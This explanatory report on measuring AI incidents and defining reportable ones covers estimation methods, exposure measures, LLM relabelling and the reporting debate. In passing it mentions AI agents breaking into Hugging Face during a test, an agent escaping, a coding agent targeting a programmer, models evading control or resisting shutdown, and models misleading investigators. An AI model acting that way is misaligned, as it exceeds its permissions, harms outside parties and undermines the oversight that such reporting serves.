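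Aviation researchers have had the same problem. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) combines accident records from many countries and contains 10,757 events that more than one authority recorded. Researchers cannot use it to estimate how many events no authority recorded, because it already includes the two global lists that would have served as independent checks.

The formula can at least be applied to lists of AI systems. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) compares countries' own inventories of government AI with a transnational one, PSTW. Its percentages imply that Norway's inventory listed 179 systems, PSTW listed 65 for Norway, and 48 appeared on both. The formula gives an estimated total of about 242 systems, compared with the 196 that appeared on at least one list.

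For France, one list has 120 systems and the other has 80, with 17 on both. These numbers give an estimated total of about 565, three times the 183 systems listed. France may have hundreds of unlisted systems, but the two lists may also define an AI system differently. If they do, the small overlap is little help in estimating how many systems are missing. An estimate from two AI incident databases would have the same weakness unless researchers first applied one definition to both.

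A more independent pair of lists would be developers' internal logs and reports from the organisations their models affected. Hugging Face, for example, detected the break-in before it knew OpenAI's agents were responsible. Even these lists would miss intrusions that neither side could detect.

### Choose a measure of exposure

Even a complete count of incidents would not be enough to compare two years, because people use AI much more than they used to. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes automated vehicles as the one area that largely avoids this problem, since miles driven are a natural measure of exposure. In hiring, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many individual decisions AI affects.

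Hospitals could measure exposure by counting every output from an AI system, every AI recommendation to which a clinician responds, or every patient visit that involves AI. Suppose ten patients suffer harm in a year with 100,000 outputs, 5,000 recommendations and 1,000 visits. The rate is 0.01% per output, 0.2% per recommendation or 1% per visit. If additional background alerts then doubled the number of outputs, the rate per output would halve without any patient being safer.

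Usage figures from AI companies can help, but using them may require many assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots respond badly to Americans who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to all American chatbot users, whose weekly number they estimated at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

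They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate that about 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. The number of conversations with bad responses therefore rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the rate fell from 60% to about 33%.

This is more informative than a count of news stories, but the falling rate comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own tests. Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that the results held for real conversations and for other companies' chatbots. If responses in real conversations improved much less than those in the tests, the rate may have barely changed. Their model gave only a 59% probability that the risk per conversation had fallen while use had grown.

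Their estimate for automated vehicles is firmer. They counted 537 crashes over an estimated 57 million miles in 2024, and 1,021 over an estimated 187 million miles in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.4. They did not correct for the June 2025 amendment, which removed some minor crashes from the record. But even if the amendment removed a third of the reports in the second half of the year, the corrected rate for 2025 would be about 6.8, so most of the fall would remain.

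The best measure depends on the incident. The number of weekly users would be a poor choice for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test, not serving customers. The number of test runs in which agents could have reached the internet would be more relevant, but only developers have that figure. For deliberate misuse there may be no good measure, since attackers do not report their attempts and many failed attacks go unnoticed. Mengesha and colleagues could not determine a trend in risk for either AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or deepfake scams.

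### Relabel old reports with language models

Language models make it much cheaper to classify old reports under a new scheme. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes the tool he built for AIID's reports. For each incident, a model first summarises what happened and assigns it to risk categories. In a second request, the model rates the severity of each harm, using only structured information because commentary in the original articles had caused mistakes. In spot checks, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents.

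Allmendinger and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to label all 9,001 incidents in their merged list. On a sample of 100, its agreement with a human was 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mylius's tool had a different task, so this score does not directly measure progress since then. Some labels were harder than others. When a smaller model repeated part of the work, agreement between the two models on who had deployed the AI system was as low as 0.66.

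People disagree about these judgements too. In a small test by Mengesha and colleagues, four people decided which incidents matched a question about chatbots and self-harm. The average kappa was 0.68 between pairs of people and 0.81 between a person and the model. The test was too small to show that the model was better, but the model is clearly not always wrong when it disagrees with one person.

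Relabelling can greatly change a total. In September 2026, AIM listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards. Allmendinger and colleagues used language models to remove events that caused no actual harm and to merge duplicates, which left 6,129 incidents that were not already in AIID or AIAAIC. They instructed the models to keep two records separate when unsure, so some duplicates probably remain. The kappa of 0.92 measures the accuracy of the labels, not of the merging.

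The choice of categories also affects the result. For 1,901 of the incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether the company involved had disclosed that type of risk to investors. With 24 types of risk, 50% of the incidents had no matching disclosure before or after the event. With seven broader types, the share was 42%, and when a disclosure of any AI harm counted as a match, it was 26%. Machine labelling makes it practical to try several schemes and check whether a conclusion holds under each.

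A model cannot recover facts that nobody recorded. Only 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents have a known start date, so anyone charting incidents by year has to place the rest by the date in the database. Changing the model can also create a break in series. Mylius's tool used the latest version of Claude Sonnet, and a later version might label the same report differently. To keep the series comparable, researchers would need to keep using the old model or relabel the whole archive with the new one.

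### A checklist for reading an incident total

Most readers will not have the data or time to apply these methods, but they can still check a few things before they rely on a total:

1. Find out whether the total counts events, reports, victims or causes.
2. Check how severe an event must be, and whether near misses and unproven allegations count.
3. Find out who has to report and what they may withhold. A total of zero means little if nobody had to report.
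4. Look for changes in the law, the editorial rules or the software during the period, and for earlier figures recalculated under the new definition.
5. Check whether a chart shows when events happened or when somebody added them, and whether the publisher is still revising past years.
6. Compare the count with a measure of use that suits the harm, and see whether another reasonable measure gives a different answer.
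7. Take the square root of a small count as a rough guide to chance. A rise from nine incidents to 12 could easily be luck.
8. If two sources show the same trend, check whether they rely on the same reports.

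## How widely should a reportable AI incident be defined?

Statistical methods cannot recover events that nobody had to report, so several research groups want the law to define AI incidents more widely. The AI industry's main safety body has argued for a narrow definition. Much of the disagreement depends on what a report would involve, because a wide definition adds little work if a report is a short notice, but much more if every report leads to an investigation.

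### The case for a wide definition

In September 2026 GovAI recommended that lawmakers extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It pointed out that people had learned of that year's incidents from independent researchers, companies that had been hacked, government testers and the developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

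Under the state laws, a developer must report a model's deception only if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that developers often could not determine this without an investigation, which is one of the things a report is meant to prompt. They would make the theft of a model or a loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or a failure of safeguards.

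They also stress that developers' internal models are usually more capable than their public ones and may have fewer safeguards. This point was less prominent in earlier proposals. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) called for mandatory reporting only after deployment, which could have excluded most of the testing incidents of 2026.

Near misses matter partly because they are so common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a review of incident reporting in nine American industries, cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. The ratio for AI may be very different, but a law that only required reports of incidents that caused harm would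 probably miss most of the useful evidence.

Supporters of including near misses don't all define the term the same way. Wei and Heim would call an AI agent's harmless escape a near miss, while NIST, NSA and CISA already count it as an incident.

Cybersecurity offers some evidence that reporting rules can reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite a study in which consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Complaints are only a rough measure of theft, but the result suggests that a badly drawn exemption can lead to more harm as well as distort the statistics.

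Some members of Congress also favour wider reporting. A House bill of 25 June 2026 would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) describes what appears to be the same bill and says it would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about events such as a model trying to evade control, gain unauthorised access or resist being shut down.

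### The case for a narrow definition

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out the industry's position in May 2026, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that mandatory reports should cover specific events above concrete thresholds, while near misses and other early warnings should be left mainly to voluntary sharing.

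One of its concerns is the burden on companies. If a deadline comes before a developer can find the cause of an incident, the developer must either rush out an unreliable report or meet an unrealistic demand. But the current state laws require very little. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists four items for a report in New York: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena argue that a requirement this light can cover many kinds of event, and that lawmakers should save narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. Their argument works for short notices, but it doesn't justify applying all of GovAI's proposals to every near miss, since those proposals include independent investigations and plans to fix each failure.

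The forum also warns that a broad definition could bury serious reports among trivial ones. Wei and Heim agree that a threshold can be too low, but a large volume of reports can be manageable, as it is in aviation. NASA's confidential system has received more than two million reports since the mid-1970s, or roughly 40,000 a year, and still reveals hazards that other sources miss. OpenAI's broad disclosure rule had produced only 19 published cases by mid-October. That number would be far higher if each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face required its own report, so a broad definition needs a rule for grouping events with the same cause. The forum is also right that the agency would need enough staff to read the reports.

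Vague definitions are a legitimate concern, but a definition can be wide without being vague. For example, "any unauthorised access to another organisation's computers" is wide and fairly precise, whereas "materially increased catastrophic risk" is narrow and vague. Companies can exploit vague wording. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers avoided giving American regulators documents about defects by denying that the problems were related to safety. One carmaker later recalled its cars for the same problems.

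Legal exposure is a harder objection to answer. Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. That risk already gives companies a reason to keep fewer records, and Wei and Heim warn that reporting rules produce less information when they do. A narrow definition would not remove the risk, though. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in even though a state official had said the break-in fell below the reporting threshold. The better response is to limit how courts and regulators can use the reports.

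The reports could also be dangerous if they describe the software flaw that let an agent escape. That is a reason to restrict who can read them, as California does, but not to leave the event uncounted. Even the copies that California's legislators see may have trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). Arnold and Llerena accept the need for confidentiality but want governments to be able to warn other companies that use the vulnerable software.

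### Four possible compromises

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose mandatory reports for a defined set of incidents, voluntary reports for others, and a separate channel for the public. Aviation works similarly. Airlines must report certain accidents to the FAA, which also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

The voluntary part is hard to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential system modelled on aviation's and also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim fear that AI may be more like rail, because developers compete fiercely and have almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's programmes. But so few companies train frontier models that everyone would notice if one refused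 to take part.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum says the agreement has led to concrete safety improvements, but in November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of how it is used unclear. The companies share this information with one another rather than with the public, so the public cannot count what is reported.

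A public channel might also receive few reports. In a European survey of people who had problems with products, 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. A rule could therefore require chatbot companies to pass on serious complaints, so that users don't need to know which agency to contact.

Arnold and Llerena propose tiers of incidents with different reporting deadlines. They would require rapid reports only for the few incidents that need an urgent response from the police or other authorities. For others, a developer could send a brief notice and add the details later, or include the event in a periodic report. This would largely meet the industry's objection to rushed analysis.

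Wei and Heim also suggest an early notice followed by a fuller report, but their example comes from the EU AI Act, not from one of the nine industries. The closest American model is NHTSA's order on automated vehicles, which requires five-day and monthly reports. Nuclear power uses a different kind of tier, in which national systems send the International Atomic Energy Agency only the reports with lessons for other countries.

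Tiered reporting gives companies a reason to put an event in the slower tier. It also doesn't help when a developer takes ten weeks to notice an incident, as Anthropic did with the false murder tip.

GovAI wants governments to test legal "safe harbours" that reward candid, early reporting. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in the reporting system, and penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting. If a model injured someone, such protection could stop the victim from using the report in court but still let them sue using other evidence.

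An AI safe harbour would again be modelled on aviation's protected reporting, but it would shield a company, whereas aviation's system mainly shields individual pilots and controllers. The protection may still encourage reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports.

It also matters who receives incident reports. Wei and Heim found that few systems both learn from mistakes and punish them successfully, because the threat of punishment discourages people from reporting. In aviation, NASA collects the confidential reports and the FAA enforces the rules. Illinois will instead send its AI reports to two offices, including the attorney general's, so developers there may be especially cautious about what they write.

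GovAI wants independent investigations of the most serious incidents, those above a set threshold, as do Dixon and Frase. The model is the NTSB, which investigates accidents but has no power to regulate. Companies and outside experts can take part in its investigations, which gives them access to information and a reason to cooperate. A similar body for AI could have set its own terms after the Hugging Face break-in, whereas METR and Redwood Research had to accept OpenAI's limits on the dates and topics they could examine.

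An investigator would still depend on the developer's logs, and perhaps on explanations from the models themselves. Matias and Zhang (2026) warn in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that no method reliably prevents this. A company that wants to avoid an investigation will also want its incident to fall just below the reporting threshold.

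These proposals are fairly compatible. The best combination would probably require a short notice for each event on a precise list, including escapes that cause no harm and thefts of models, while leaving reports of vaguer warning signs voluntary and reserving full investigations for a few serious cases.

### Can people apply a definition consistently?

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding how governments should respond to an AI incident and applied them to ten cases. The possible outcomes are "escalate" (the incident needs international coordination), "alert" (other countries should receive information or support) and "discard" (no international response is necessary).

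| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude for espionage | Escalate | Met a condition for immediate escalation |
| Thousands of people used Grok to make sexual deepfakes | Escalate | Many smaller harms, assessed together |
| Researchers accessed an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychological harm | Escalate | Many smaller harms, assessed together |
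| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | A warning sign, but not severe enough to escalate |
| Alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, in India | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military use excluded |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |
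| Russian influence campaigns used AI-generated news | Escalate | A pattern of lasting harm across borders |
| A Russian network planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | A pattern of lasting harm across borders |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as the espionage, and less well for the deepfakes and the psychological harm. An incident had to reach level 4 out of 5 to be escalated on grounds of severity. Gomez and colleagues write that both cases met this threshold once they grouped the individual harms. But they also write that neither case exceeded level 3 in any single category, and that the criteria had no way to combine categories. Two of the five escalations therefore seem to rest more on the assessors' judgement than on the written rule.

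The test also can't show whether different people would reach the same results. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents, wrote the criteria and applied them. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently, but they did not measure agreement. A stronger test would have several people independently classify a larger set of incidents using only the written rules.

Even so, the exercise exposed problems with existing laws. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, but a developer would first have to list all the relevant obligations and work out how a breach of each would appear in its data. California's cutoffs of 50 casualties and $1 billion are much easier to apply but exclude many serious events. The EU's rules for digital failures in finance offer a compromise, with several measurable thresholds that include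 more than 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours, and costs above €100,000.

### Many small harms and interacting systems

At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. A law that assesses each image separately might never require a report, even if the total harm is enormous. Financial firms in the EU have to combine digital incidents that share a root cause, and Gomez and colleagues recommend a similar rule for AI.

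Grouping is less useful for harm with no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of serious mental health problems. The company would have to report constantly if every such harm triggered a report, but the problem would never appear in the record if none did. Gomez and colleagues propose tracking the usual rate and reporting when it rises too far, as banks do for fraud. If 7 in 10,000 users normally showed these signs, the company might have to report a rise to 9 in 10,000.

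This would require companies to agree on categories and measure them continuously, which they don't do yet. It could also make a high rate of harm seem acceptable just because it was stable, so regulators would need to publish the rate as well as any sudden increases.

Some harms arise when several AI systems interact. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, give the example of German petrol stations whose pricing algorithms reacted to one another and raised prices without the companies agreeing to do so. Each algorithm may have worked as intended, leaving no company with a malfunction to report. They criticise the EU's draft guidelines on serious incidents for assuming that a single system causes each incident, and call for a way for researchers, users and whistleblowers to report incidents. Outsiders may be the first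 to notice such a pattern, because each company sees mainly its own system.

### Open models and agent tools

Matias and Zhang want New York to look beyond the frontier models its law covers. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on ordinary devices could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A threshold based on the computing power used in training could miss these tools, as well as such a worm and the models that power it.

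An alternative to a computing-power threshold would be to judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can control. This matches the danger more closely, but regulators would find it harder to apply because independence is a matter of degree and can't be reduced to a single number as computing power can. Cost is also a stronger objection for a small software firm than for OpenAI.

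The developer of an open model may not know what happens after someone downloads it, so Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend along the supply chain. Pesticides provide a precedent, with farm workers, doctors, hospitals, laboratories and poison control centres reporting poisonings because the manufacturer may never hear about a sick customer. But it can be impossible to identify who should report an AI incident. For example, nobody has identified the operator or the underlying model of the agent that targeted a programmer.

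### Rules that keep the record comparable

Arnold and Llerena expect the right definition to change as people learn which events matter, and they want regulators to have the power to update it. That is sensible for a new technology, but each update could create another break in the series, making incident counts before and after it harder to compare. Four rules would reduce this problem.

First, a regulator should publish each definition with a version number, a starting date and the reason for any change, and should change it only at the start of a reporting year. The federal guidance of October 2026 already has a version number, 1.0. For the first year after a change, officials could classify every event under both the old and new definitions and publish both totals.

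A state that changes its definition also needs to recalculate its earlier counts, which requires records of events that did not count at the time. Suppose a state counts only incidents that cause injury and records two in 2027. In 2029 it starts to count every break-in by an AI agent and records 30. If developers had kept records of all their agents' break-ins, the state might find that there were 25 in 2027, so break-ins rose by 20% while the official count rose fifteenfold. GovAI recommends a rule about what developers must preserve, and this rule should therefore be wider than the rule about what they must report.

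A regulator should also publish the number of reports that it exempted or left out. It might say that it received 40 notices, classified two as critical, judged 31 to be below the threshold and was still reviewing seven. These figures would not help an attacker, and they would show that a low incident total did not mean the regulator had received few notices.

Someone other than the reporting company should decide whether an event counts as a reportable incident. On New York's form, developers explain why an incident qualifies, so the state may never learn of an event that the developer thinks does not qualify. The law could instead require a notice whenever certain facts are present, such as an agent entering an outside system without permission, and leave the classification to officials. Officials would also need a way to check for missing notices. Americans for Responsible Innovation's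 *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Officials may prefer a low incident count. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid collecting reports that could make them look bad, which is an argument for having a body that does not regulate the industry collect and classify the reports. A second team could then reclassify a random sample each year without seeing the original decisions. If the two teams disagreed about one event in five, readers would know that a 10% rise in the total might be due to differences in how people classified events.
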